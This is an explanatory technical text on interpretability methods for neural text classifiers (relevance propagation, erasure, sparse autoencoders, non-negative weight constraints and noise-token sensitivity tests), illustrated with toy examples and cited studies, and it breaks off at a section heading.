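When the input consists of word vectors, the gradient for each word is also a vector, with one entry for every number in the word's vector. Hechtlinger ranked words by the length of this gradient vector in a convolutional network that reads three words at a time. Length is never negative, so the ranking doesn't separate words that support a label from words that count against it. The top phrases for one positive review included both "moving highly entertaining" and "unconvincing i can't". In "ape was outstanding", "ape" had the largest gradient, probably because the network processed it together with the next two words.

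### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradients measure how a score would change, and they can be large for words that aren't in the document. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the score itself among the words that are present. It starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit k passes its relevance R(k) to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R(j←k) = R(k) × z(j,k) / Σ z(i,k)

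z(j,k) = x(j) × w(j,k) + b(k)/n

Here x(j) is the value of input j, w(j,k) is its weight into unit k, b(k) is the unit's bias, and n is the number of inputs to the unit. The sum runs over all inputs i of the unit. In practice, a small constant in the denominator keeps the division stable when the sum is close to zero. An input's relevance is the total of what it receives from all units, so the relevance scores of all words add up to the classifier's score, apart from the effect of that constant.

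For "wheat oil said", the toy score of −0.5 consists of 0.3 from unit A and −0.8 from unit B. Unit A passes 2.0 to "wheat", −1.8 to "oil" and 0.1 to "said". Unit B passes 1.0, −1.6 and −0.2 to the same words. The totals are 3.0 for "wheat", −3.4 for "oil" and −0.1 for "said", which add up to −0.5. "Harvest" doesn't occur in this document, so its relevance is zero, although its gradient is 2.0.

Biases can make the results misleading. The constrained toy network gives "oil said" a score of −0.9, the sum of 0.1 from unit C and the constant −1.0. LRP passes all of the −0.9 to unit C and then to "said", the only word in the document with a weight above zero. "Said" then appears to be the reason for the oil prediction, although it raises the score by 0.1.

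To build a word list for each newsgroup, Arras and colleagues ran LRP on every test post and ranked words by their highest relevance in any post. The linear classifier's lists contain some odd words. "She" ranks twentieth for the medical group because one post contains it 18 times. The space group's list includes "henry" and "nicho", names that occur mostly or only in that group's training posts. Arras and colleagues found the convolutional network's lists more meaningful. Some words in these lists never occurred in the training posts, but their vectors resemble those of words that did.

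Word rankings within a single document depend heavily on the method. For the convolutional network, LRP and squared gradients ranked the same word first in 81.9% of the posts examined. The top two words matched in 42.6% of posts, and the top four in 4.0%.

### Erasing words

Erasure removes a word, runs the network again and measures the difference. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the loss, −log P, where P is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If S is the loss for the full text and S′ is the loss without the word, the word's importance is the average of

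(S′ − S) / S

over the examples that contain it. A positive value means that removing the word makes the correct label less probable. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the published scores follow this convention.)

For a network that reads film reviews in both directions, the highest-ranking words were "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). Positive and negative words appear together because the score is calculated for whichever label is correct. The score depends strongly on how confident the network was before the word was removed. If removing a word lowers P from 0.99 to 0.5, its importance is 68, but a drop from 0.6 to 0.2 gives an importance of only about 2.2.

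Words with negative importance can help explain errors, because the network does better without them. Li and colleagues found that "lacks" had negative importance in a favourable review that mentioned what a film "lacks in originality" before praising it. They found the same for "best" in a review that said the best way to enjoy the film was to expect little.

The table compares three methods applied to the toy network's score for "wheat oil said". Erasure here means the score with the word minus the score without it.

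| Word | Gradient | Relevance | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheat | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| oil | −3.4 | −3.4 | −2.6 |
| said | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

"Wheat" has a smaller effect under erasure because unit A's output can fall only from 0.3 to zero. The erasure values add up to −1.4, not to the score of −0.5 as the relevance values do.

Erasure measures an actual change in the network's output, but removing one word at a time can hide the effect of words that support the same prediction. The toy network classifies "wheat harvest said" as a grain story, and still does so if either "wheat" or "harvest" is removed. If both are removed, the score is −0.1 and the prediction changes to oil. Someone who removed one word at a time and counted only changed predictions would conclude that neither word matters. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction,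 which avoids this problem but requires many more runs of the network.

They also erased hidden units, by setting a unit's output to zero. In networks that label parts of speech, single units generally mattered less in the higher layers, where the information was spread across more units.

### Letting people switch off features

In *FIND* (2020), Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni combined relevance scores with the removal of hidden units. Their convolutional networks had 30 units in the last hidden layer, which they called features. They started LRP at a feature instead of the output and collected from the training documents the phrases that activated it. They showed these phrases in a word cloud, with larger type for those that activated the feature more strongly.

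Ten online workers looked at each word cloud and chose the class it fitted. If the majority choice differed from the class the feature's outgoing weights supported, the researchers permanently set those weights to zero. They then retrained the remaining outgoing weights on the original documents.

In a first experiment with restaurant reviews, the researchers ranked the features by the workers' answers and disabled ten at a time. Accuracy was 72.0% with all features, 66.0% without the ten best and 74.2% without the ten worst. One would expect this order if people can judge features from word clouds. However, the results are averages of three networks whose accuracy varied by several percentage points, so the small gain from removing the worst features is weak evidence.

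The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the classes, from later experiments. The web pages and music reviews come from different sources than the training documents.

| Training documents | Test documents | Features disabled (average) | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts on Christianity or atheism | Similar posts | 14.3 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts on Christianity or atheism | Web pages on religion | 14.3 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
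| Reviews of clothing | Similar reviews | 6 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Reviews of clothing | Reviews of music | 6 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses | Similar biographies | 11.3 | 0.950 | 0.934 |

On the newsgroup posts, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.0%, but performance on the web pages clearly improved. Many of the word clouds for atheism included names of people who posted in the group, such as "Keith" and "Schneider", which don't help classify web pages. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared the edited networks only with the originals, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the workers' choices and how much from having fewer features.

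For the biographies, the workers' edits were meant to reduce gender bias. The network had often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. After the edits, the gap in error rates between the sexes narrowed considerably.

The same procedure failed on abusive messages, where it increased the bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers had kept these features because they were relevant to abuse. The method was also less successful with a network that reads words in order. Disabling the features that workers rated as average lowered performance more than disabling those they rated best, possibly because the word clouds didn't describe the features accurately.

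A feature that responds to several patterns is hard to fix this way, since disabling it removes the useful patterns along with the harmful ones. Larger models would also take much more work. BERT, for example, has 768 features in its last layer, compared with 30 in these networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

Recent work tries to separate these patterns before anyone describes them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If h is the list of activations in the layer, the autoencoder computes

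z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where z contains the features and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of z. The penalty pushes most features to zero. Another version simply keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

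*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies that version to a BERT model that classifies news articles. For each token, a word or part of a word, the autoencoder turns 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which only 8 can be active. The paper's software shows the text around the tokens that activate a feature most and the classes the model predicts for those articles. For example, one feature responds to sports statistics and is active mostly in articles the model correctly classifies as sports.

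Five doctoral students who tried the software generally liked it, but wanted to see whole articles instead of short excerpts. Words outside an excerpt can affect a feature, so copying only the excerpt into the test box sometimes changed the activations. Some features had no clear meaning.

Lists of top tokens vary in quality in other work too. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes one feature whose top tokens include "matrix", "rows" and "theta", which clearly suggest mathematics. Another feature's list mixes "think", "formula" and "remember" with common function words, and the paper calls the interpretation of that feature only suggestive.

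Researchers often have a language model read the excerpts and describe what they have in common. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also uses a language model to judge the quality of such descriptions. It instructs the model to reject features whose strongest tokens have unrelated meanings, even if the surrounding text is similar, and to be cautious about vague descriptions such as "things" or "important words".

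#### Influence and coherence

A feature that is easy to describe may have little influence on the classifier. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of extracting 20 features from language models that classify text, using seven models and four datasets. They measured a feature's influence by setting it to zero and counting how often the predicted class changed in sentences where the feature had been active. They measured its coherence by using a separate model to calculate how similar those sentences were in meaning.

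The paper's own method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the language model's predictions, and penalises features that are active in too many sentences. HI-Concept, an earlier method, trains its features to influence the prediction. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | BERT: predictions changed | BERT: coherence | Llama 8B: predictions changed | Llama 8B: coherence |
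|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |

ClassifSAE's features were more coherent than HI-Concept's on all seven models, but HI-Concept's features had more influence on every model except Llama. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods don't yet fully combine influence and interpretability.

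#### Token lists from a feature's weights

Activation-based descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, like those of ordinary hidden units, show only what tends to occur when a feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026) make this criticism in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* and instead derive two token lists from the weights, without using any documents. They rank the tokens most likely to activate a feature by taking the dot product of its incoming weights with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. A similar calculation with the outgoing weights ranks the tokens that the feature makes the language model more likely to produce.

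Some lists are very clear, such as one with "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". But only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 language models passed the researchers' test for a coherent list of output tokens. That share depends on the test's thresholds, which the researchers chose partly by inspecting examples. Setting a feature with a coherent list to zero usually changed the top token's score far more than removing a comparable feature without such a list.

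In Llama 3.1 8B, the weights into a feature gave coherent token lists mostly in the earliest layers and almost never after the first third of the model. Coherent lists of output tokens were rare in early layers, but more than half of the features in the last layer had one.

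## Forcing weights to be non-negative, and what it does to word lists

The methods described so far leave the trained network unchanged. Developers can also change the training to make the network's word lists easier to read, for example by forbidding negative weights.

### Units that can only add

In the toy network, unit A has positive weights for "wheat" and "harvest" and a weight of −1.8 for "oil". The story "wheat oil oil" therefore gives a sum of 2.0 − 3.6 = −1.6, and the unit outputs zero. Someone who read only the positive words would expect a high output, because the story mentions wheat. To predict the output, a reader has to weigh the positive words against the negative ones.

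Unit C has no negative weights, so no word can cancel the effect of another. If the inputs record word presence or counts, every document that contains a word with weight w gives an output of at least w + b, where b is the unit's bias. For "wheat" and unit C, this minimum is 2.0.

In the lecture abstract *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, Zurada gives such cancellation as one reason why networks with hidden layers are hard to understand. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, based their remedy partly on non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of word counts by adding up a few topics. Each topic gives every word a weight of zero or more. Because the method never subtracts anything, each topic describes a part of the documents that contain it.

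The constraint also limits how training can divide weight between words that always occur together. A constrained network can't learn weights of 10 for "wheat" and −6.5 for "harvest", as in the earlier example. It can still learn 3.5 and 0, so "harvest" may be missing from the list even though it occurs in the same texts as "wheat".

### Three ways to train non-negative weights

The simplest method resets negative weights to zero after each training update. If a weight is 0.1 and an update lowers it by 0.3, it becomes −0.2 and the program sets it to 0. A later update can raise it again.

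Another method trains a number v for each weight, which can be positive or negative, and calculates the weight from it, for example as w = max(0, v). *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) uses a transformation of this kind. With max(0, v), a weight can get stuck at zero, because while v is negative, a small change in v doesn't change the weight, so the gradient from the training documents is zero.

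Ayinde and Zurada instead used a penalty that applies only to negative weights. For each weight w, training adds this amount to the total it tries to minimise:

f(w) = α₁ × Γ(w) + (α₂/2) × w² if w < 0

f(w) = 0 if w ≥ 0

Γ is a smoothed absolute value:

Γ(w) = |w| if |w| > κ

Γ(w) = w²/(2κ) + κ/2 if |w| ≤ κ

They set α₁ to 0.0003, α₂ to 0.003 and κ to 0.1. They smooth the absolute value because its sharp corner at zero can make training unstable.

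An earlier version of the method had only the squared term, which pushes large negative weights strongly towards zero but has little effect on small ones, so many weights remained slightly negative. Ayinde and Zurada added the absolute value to deal with these, since its push stays the same as a weight approaches zero, but the smoothing undoes much of that benefit. The table shows how strongly each penalty pushes a weight towards zero, measured by the slope of the penalty at that weight.

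| Weight | Squared term only | Plus exact absolute value | Plus smoothed absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.00300 | 0.00330 | 0.00330 |
| −0.1 | 0.00030 | 0.00060 | 0.00060 |
| −0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.00033 | 0.00006 |

For a weight of −0.01, adding the exact absolute value to the squared term would make the push 11 times as strong, while the smoothed version only doubles it.

Even with a penalty, a weight can stay negative if this reduces the network's errors by more than it adds in penalty. Ayinde and Zurada therefore claim only that most weights become non-negative. On photographs of toys, their autoencoder's weights were mostly positive, whereas those of the earlier version were spread almost evenly on both sides of zero.

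Small negative weights can also add up. A hundred words with weights of −0.02 are enough to cancel one occurrence of "wheat" in unit C. The guaranteed minimum output therefore holds only for the first two methods, which rule out negative weights completely.

### The Reuters experiments

Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, applied the constraint to networks trained on handwritten digits and Reuters news stories. They argue that people understand complex structures by relating them to simpler, separate concepts, and report that non-negative weights made their networks easier to interpret. They compared the learned patterns with those from non-negative matrix factorization and from principal component analysis, which allows both positive and negative weights.

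Some of the improvement may come from making the weights sparse, which means that most of them are zero. Zurada's lecture abstract describes Reuters classifiers trained to have weights that are both non-negative and sparse. Sparsity alone shortens a word list, because fewer words have any weight.

Ayinde and Zurada's Reuters experiment shows in more detail how someone might read a constrained network. They used 11,413 stories from the ten largest categories, with a vocabulary of 12,317 word stems. They removed words with a frequency below 4 or above 70, then kept the 200 remaining words that were most informative about the category. If "frequency" means the number of occurrences in the collection, the upper limit would probably exclude "wheat" and "oil", since hundreds of the stories are about grain or crude oil.

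The network had 200 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and then 5 units, and a softmax output for the ten categories. Ayinde and Zurada first trained each hidden layer as an autoencoder, then added the output layer and trained the network on the labels. For comparison, they built a network of the same kind that had both positive and negative weights. In the first stage, this second network used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

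To show what the network had learned, Ayinde and Zurada listed the ten words with the strongest weights for each unit in the first layer. They drew the weights of the later layers as squares, using size to show a weight's strength and shade to show its sign. A reader can start from a category, find the second-layer units with the strongest weights to it, and then read the word lists of the first-layer units with the strongest weights to those units. The table shows how they did this for two categories.

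| Category | Second-layer units, strongest first | Word lists, strongest first |
|---|---|---|
| earn (company earnings) | 5, then 3, then 4 | 1 and 4, then 3 |
| acq (company acquisitions) | 5 and 3, then 2 | 1, 4 and 3, then 6 |

The two readings are almost the same, so they barely explain how the network distinguishes earnings stories from acquisition stories. If unit 5's weights to "earn" and "acq" are similar, the unit has almost no effect on the choice between them, even though a reader would look at it first for both.

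The passage also contradicts itself about the third word list. It first says that this list drives unit 3, which makes it important for both categories, but later says that it connects only to unit 4 and matters least. If the later statement is right, the list shouldn't appear in the reading of "acq", because unit 4 is not among the units named for that category. Following the connections by eye is evidently unreliable, even with 15 hidden units and mostly non-negative weights.

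Ayinde and Zurada used a more direct method for images. They gave a picture of a 2 to a small network that recognises the digits 1, 2 and 6, and recorded which units became active in each layer. This shows what contributed to one actual decision, whereas the interpretation of the Reuters network is based only on its weights, without any documents.

#### Was the constrained network easier to read?

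Ayinde and Zurada say the drawing of the constrained network gives much better insight into the topics than the drawing of the dropout network. They relied on their own judgement and didn't ask outside readers or calculate a coherence score.

The dropout network was also a poor choice for the comparison. In their tests on handwritten digits, autoencoders trained with dropout reconstructed images badly when they had 100 hidden units or fewer, because too few units stayed switched on. The Reuters networks had 10 and 5 hidden units. The dropout network may therefore have been hard to read because it had learned little, not because some of its weights were negative. A fairer comparison would have trained the same network in the same way but without the penalty.

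The same problem affects another of their text experiments. They trained autoencoders with 20 hidden units and plotted the hidden values for 500 stories about grain, crude oil and foreign exchange. The three groups were distinct in the constrained autoencoder's plot but overlapped in the dropout autoencoder's. The constrained version also separated the groups better than the earlier version with only the squared penalty, which is a closer comparison. But this is also a judgement about plots, and well-separated groups of documents don't necessarily come with readable word lists.

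They give accuracy figures only for images:

| Method used in the first stage of training | Handwritten digits | Photographs of toys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 97.7% | 81.4% |
| Ayinde and Zurada's penalty | 97.4% | 81.2% |
| An older non-negative autoencoder | 97.0% | 73.8% |

Their penalty reduced accuracy very little on these images, while the older method reduced it by more than seven percentage points on the toys. The loss seems to depend on how developers enforce the constraint, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Zurada's statement that better interpretability comes with a small loss of accuracy also refers to experiments on images. None of these results measures how well the Reuters network classified news stories.

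### What a single score cannot do

If a constrained network has only one output, adding a word to a document can never lower the document's score. No weight is negative, so the added word raises each sum in the first layer or leaves it unchanged. The function max(0, ·) never turns a higher sum into a lower output, so the next layer's inputs are at least as high as before. The same argument applies to each layer up to the score. The biases can be negative, but adding a word doesn't change them.

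Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) used this property in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* to prove that networks with only non-negative weights can't closely approximate some continuous functions, however many hidden units they have. An ordinary network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

Their counterexample is a function that equals 1 if exactly one of two inputs is present and 0 otherwise. A text classifier would need this function to find stories that mention either wheat or oil but not both. Because adding a word can't lower the network's score F,

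F(neither) ≤ F(wheat) ≤ F(wheat and oil)

The correct values are 0, 1 and 0. To be within 0.5 of each, the network would need a score above 0.5 for wheat alone and below 0.5 for wheat and oil together. The second score would then be lower than the first, which is impossible.

Few text classifiers need exactly this function, but Wang and colleagues describe another limit that affects ordinary tasks. Suppose a graph plots how often a story mentions wheat against how often it mentions oil. A single-output constrained network can't learn a class boundary that slopes upwards on this graph. It therefore can't classify stories by which word occurs more often, because the boundary for that task is the upward-sloping line where the counts are equal. For example, the constrained toy network would still classify "wheat oil said" as a grain story if it mentioned oil 50 times.

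It also can't learn a class that applies only when both counts fall within a middle range, because the score would have to rise as the counts enter the range and fall as they leave it.

The restriction is useful for some purposes, such as spam filtering, where it stops spammers from lowering a message's spam score by adding innocent words.

### Why softmax changes the result

One negative weight in the right place is enough to solve the "either but not both" problem, as Wang and colleagues point out. A softmax output can solve it without any. Suppose the inputs record whether "wheat" and "oil" are present, and the network has two hidden units:

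h₁ = wheat + oil

h₂ = max(0, wheat + oil − 1)

The score for the class "exactly one" is h₁, and the score for "both or neither" is 2 × h₂ + 0.5. All the weights are zero or positive, and only one bias is negative.

| Document contains | h₁ | h₂ | Score for "exactly one" | Score for "both or neither" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | both or neither |
| wheat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | exactly one |
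| oil | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | exactly one |
| wheat and oil | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | both or neither |

Neither score falls when a word is added, as the proof requires. But the prediction depends on which score is higher, and adding the second word raises the score for "both or neither" by more. The probability of "exactly one" therefore drops from 62% to 38%, even though its score rises from 1 to 2.

The proof is still correct, because it covers networks in which each output depends only on its own weighted sum, whereas softmax compares the sums with each other. Wang and colleagues add that their limits on class boundaries extend easily to tasks with more classes, but the example shows that this isn't true if each class has its own score and the classifier chooses the highest.

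In a network with non-negative weights and one sigmoid per label, adding words to a document can never remove a label, because each label depends on a single score and a fixed threshold.

#### Negative weights in the output layer

Softmax also makes it harmless to forbid negative weights in the output layer. If every class score rises by the same amount d, the probabilities stay the same, because the factor e^d cancels:

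e^(s₁+d) / (e^(s₁+d) + e^(s₂+d) + …) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Adding a constant to all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights raises every class score by that constant times the unit's output, so it doesn't change the prediction. For example, a unit with outgoing weights of 1.2 to grain, 1.2 to crude and −0.5 to trade has the same effect as one with 1.7, 1.7 and 0. Any softmax network therefore has an equivalent with non-negative output-layer weights that computes the same probabilities. Only the constraint on the earlier layers restricts what the network can compute.

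#### Separating any set of documents

Ayinde and Zurada cite a proof that networks with non-negative weights can divide a set of points into classes in any way, as long as the biases can be negative. This seems to contradict the proof by Wang and colleagues.

A short construction shows how this can be true for any set of documents coded by word presence, as long as no two contain exactly the same vocabulary words. The construction sorts the documents by how many of these words they contain and gives each document a hidden unit. For a document with n vocabulary words, the unit has a weight of 1 for each of those words, a weight of 0 for all others, and a bias of −(n − 1). It outputs 1 if a document contains all n words, and 0 otherwise.

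We then set the outgoing weights one document at a time, starting with the shortest. Each new unit outputs 0 for the earlier documents, since none of them contains all of the new document's words. Its outgoing weights can therefore correct the prediction for the new document without changing the earlier predictions. Some of these weights may have to be negative, but with a softmax output, an equivalent set of non-negative weights always exists.

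The two results are compatible because one concerns a single score and the other a comparison of two scores. A single score can't separate even three documents if the one with neither word and the one with both "wheat" and "oil" belong to one class, and the one with only "wheat" belongs to the other. Comparing two scores removes this limit. The construction has little practical value because it needs a hidden unit for every document and memorises the labels. It doesn't show that training would find good non-negative weights in a network of ordinary size.

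*Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (2017) proves a similar result for networks with two hidden layers. In these networks, the weights in the second hidden layer and the output layer have a fixed sign, but those in the first hidden layer can be positive or negative. This wouldn't help readers of word lists, because the lists come from the first layer.

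### Where the negative evidence goes

In the "either but not both" network, the two hidden units have the same word list, "wheat" and "oil", each with a weight of 1. But h₁ responds to either word, while h₂ responds only if both are present. They respond differently because they have different biases, which word lists normally omit.

If the bias is zero or positive, a ReLU with non-negative weights never cuts off, because its sum can't fall below zero. Its output in every document is the weighted sum plus the bias, so a complete list of weights describes it exactly. Unit C is an example. But a network built only from such units can do no more than a linear classifier. A network can do more only if some of its units have negative biases, and the lists for those units leave out part of what they compute.

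The constraint can also hide that a word counts against a class. An unconstrained network can detect "wheat without oil" with the single unit max(0, wheat − oil), which has a negative weight for "oil". A constrained network can use two units, one that responds to "wheat" and one that responds to "wheat" and "oil" together, and subtract the second output from the first. With softmax, it can do this by adding the second output to the competing class's score. The second unit has a positive weight for "oil", so its word list doesn't show that "oil" counts against the class, and only the outgoing weights do.

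A word's effect can also cancel out completely between the scores for different classes, as it did through a negative outgoing weight in an earlier example. If the grain score is max(0, 2 × wheat + 5 × said) and the crude score is max(0, 5 × said), "said" has the largest weight into both units but never affects the prediction, because it raises both scores equally.

Non-negative weights therefore make it easier to tell what raises a hidden unit's output. A reader still needs the unit's bias and the differences between its outgoing weights to find out how it affects the prediction.

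### A comparison on images of clothing

In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), Chu, Hu and colleagues tested constraints that Chorowski and Zurada had proposed. They compared classifiers on telling ankle boots from bags and on the harder task of telling coats from pullovers. The inputs were the brightness values of 784 pixels. The neural networks had hidden layers of 8 and 2 units and a two-class softmax output.

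They also trained logistic regression, which has a single score. With only one score, the constraint treats the two classes differently, so they trained the constrained version twice, swapping the labels the second time. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Classifier | Boots and bags | Coats and pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unconstrained | 99.7% | 83.9% |
| Logistic regression, constrained | 77.6% | 69.8% |
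| Logistic regression, constrained, labels swapped | 98.9% | 79.1% |
| Neural network, unconstrained | 99.9% | 86.8% |
| Neural network, constrained | 99.9% | 86.7% |

The results fit the argument about softmax. With a single score, bright pixels can only count as evidence for one of the two classes, so the choice of class matters a lot. On boots and bags, swapping the labels raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. The network with two scores could use some bright pixels as evidence for one class and other bright pixels for the other, and it lost almost no accuracy. But it also had hidden layers, so the second score may not explain the whole difference. Logistic regression with two non-negative scores would have been a useful comparison.

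If the labels were swapped, the single-output toy network would similarly learn weights for "oil" and "barrel" instead of the grain words, and its word list would describe the other class.

Chu and colleagues also measured how complicated the networks were. In a ReLU network, all inputs that activate the same hidden units go through the same linear classifier. Their method, OpenBox, finds these groups of inputs and calculates the weights of each linear classifier exactly. On the training images of boots and bags, the unconstrained network used 78 different linear classifiers. The constrained network used 3, one of which handled 7,988 of the 8,000 images. On coats and pullovers, the number fell only from 23 to 18, but one linear classifier in the constrained network handled more than 98% of the images.

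A likely reason is that brightness values and weights are both non-negative here, so a unit's sum falls below zero only if its bias is negative enough. Word counts are never negative either, so constrained text classifiers may also be close to linear. One set of weights would then describe how the network treats nearly all documents.

Chu and colleagues displayed the weights as pictures to judge whether they were understandable. The constrained network's pictures highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers, while the unconstrained network's pictures looked cluttered. As in the Reuters experiment, the researchers made this judgement themselves. They also applied the non-negativity and sparsity constraints together, so the cleaner pictures could be due to sparsity. The results may not carry over to text, because neighbouring words in a vocabulary don't form visible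 shapes as neighbouring pixels do.

### Splitting a network that is already trained

Recent work offers a way to get units that only add without restricting the network. Zimmermann and Loho describe a method that rewrites any trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks with non-negative weights. They start from the identity

max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b

For a hidden unit in the first layer, a is the total contribution of the words with positive weights, and b is the total contribution of the words with negative weights, with the minus signs removed. For unit A and the document "wheat oil said", a is 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1 and b is 1.8. The first part, max(a, b), is 2.1, and subtracting the second part, b, gives the unit's usual output of 0.3. Adding a word to the document can never lower either part.

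The split gives a mathematical reason for listing a unit's most positive and most negative words separately. However, the two lists don't show that the negative words appear in both parts of the split. For "oil said", a is 0.1 and b is 1.8, so both parts equal 1.8 and the output is zero.

In deeper networks, the values in both parts grow very large from layer to layer because nothing is subtracted along the way. Zimmermann and Loho keep them manageable by shifting both parts by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

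They tested the method on image classifiers by using the two parts to highlight the pixels responsible for a prediction. For one widely used network, four of their variants each had the best result on one of the six measures, and an existing method, LayerCAM, was better on the other two. These tests measured how well the highlighted areas explained predictions about photographs, and did not involve word lists.

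Some other networks impose a similar restriction through their structure. *Morphological* networks combine their inputs mainly by adding constants and taking maximums or minimums. *Training Deep Morphological Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that one class of them can reproduce an ordinary weighted sum only if no weight is negative and the weights add up to at most 1. A network in that class couldn't reproduce unit C, whose weights add up to 3.8.

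Zimmermann and Loho also trained new networks directly as the difference between two networks with non-negative weights. On handwritten digits, fully connected networks of this kind were slightly more accurate than a single network of the same design. In one version, the first network received the image and the second received the same image with dark and light reversed. The first responded mainly to strokes that were present, and the second to strokes that were missing.

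A text classifier could use the same arrangement by giving the second network a 1 for every absent word. Its word lists would then show directly which missing words affect the score. But nearly all vocabulary words are absent from any given document, so thousands of small weights would contribute to every sum in the second network, and a list of the ten largest might explain very little of the total.

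## How to test a classifier with meaningless inserted tokens

Forbidding negative weights can make a hidden unit's word list easier to read, but the network can still respond to input that carries no information. Researchers can test for this by adding a noise token to a document and comparing the classifier's outputs with and without it. The token has no meaning, so the correct label stays the same. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) states the general rule that a prediction should not change when a change to the text preserves the correct label and is irrelevant to the task.

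The test requires only the classifier's output, not labels or weights. But to interpret the result, the experimenter must know whether the token occurred in the training documents.

### Sensitivity and flip rate

If f(x) is the score of document x, x + t is the same document with token t added, and N is the number of documents, then:

signed sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ [f(x + t) − f(x)]

absolute sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ |f(x + t) − f(x)|

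flip rate = (number of documents whose predicted class changes) / N

The table shows the toy networks' scores before and after adding one noise token. A positive score means grain.

| Document | Unconstrained | with zq1 | with zq2 | Constrained | with zq1 | with zq2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheat said | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| oil said | −1.8 | −1.4 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
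| wheat oil said | −0.5 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

In the unconstrained network, the absolute sensitivity is 0.47 for both tokens, but the signed sensitivity is 0.47 for zq1 and −0.47 for zq2. An experimenter who averaged the signed values would get zero and might wrongly conclude that the network ignores noise. In the constrained network, both measures give 0.2 for zq1 and 0 for zq2. The two measures always agree in a single-output constrained network with count inputs, because an added token can't lower the score.

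The flip rate depends on how close the documents are to the boundary between the classes. In the unconstrained network, inserting zq1 changes the class of "wheat oil said", whose score was closest to zero, but not the classes of the other two documents. Counting flips in each direction separately is also useful, as *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) recommends for a classifier that detects smiles. The paper's basic formula averages the new label minus the old one, so equal numbers of flips in opposite directions cancel out.

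A change in accuracy is a poor substitute for the flip rate. If an insertion makes 10 of 100 predictions wrong and corrects 8 others, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, but the flip rate is 18%.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, used similar measures to test how classifiers respond to names. They replaced pronouns in online comments with the names of controversial public figures. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same comment averaged more than 0.10. Scores for an individual document can therefore differ more between names than the names' averages do, though the gap between extremes also tends to grow with the number of names tested.

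Prabhakaran and colleagues estimated that a new name could change the label of roughly 10–40% of the comments classified as toxic, depending on the threshold. Their measure leaves out comments that are non-toxic both before and after the change, whereas a flip rate counts all comments. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are labelled toxic, and a new name removes the label from 10 of them and adds it to 10 others. The flip rate is 2%, because 20 of the 1,000 labels change. Their measure is 1 − 90/110, or 18%, because 90 comments are labelled toxic both times and 110 are labelled toxic at least once.

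Names also have meaning, so a change in score isn't always a mistake. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that a comment comparing someone to Hitler should get a different score from one comparing them to Gandhi. Noise tokens avoid this problem because they have no meaning.

### Three kinds of noise token

What an insertion measures depends on what happened to the token's weights in training.

| Noise token | Weights after training | What sensitivity measures |
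|---|---|---|
| Outside the vocabulary | None of its own | Nothing, or the response to a shared "unknown" input |
| In the vocabulary but absent from the training documents | Starting values, possibly reduced by weight decay | Mostly how training started |
| Scattered at random through the training documents | Partly learned from chance associations with the classes | Overfitting, which means learning patterns that hold only in the training documents |

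#### Tokens outside the vocabulary

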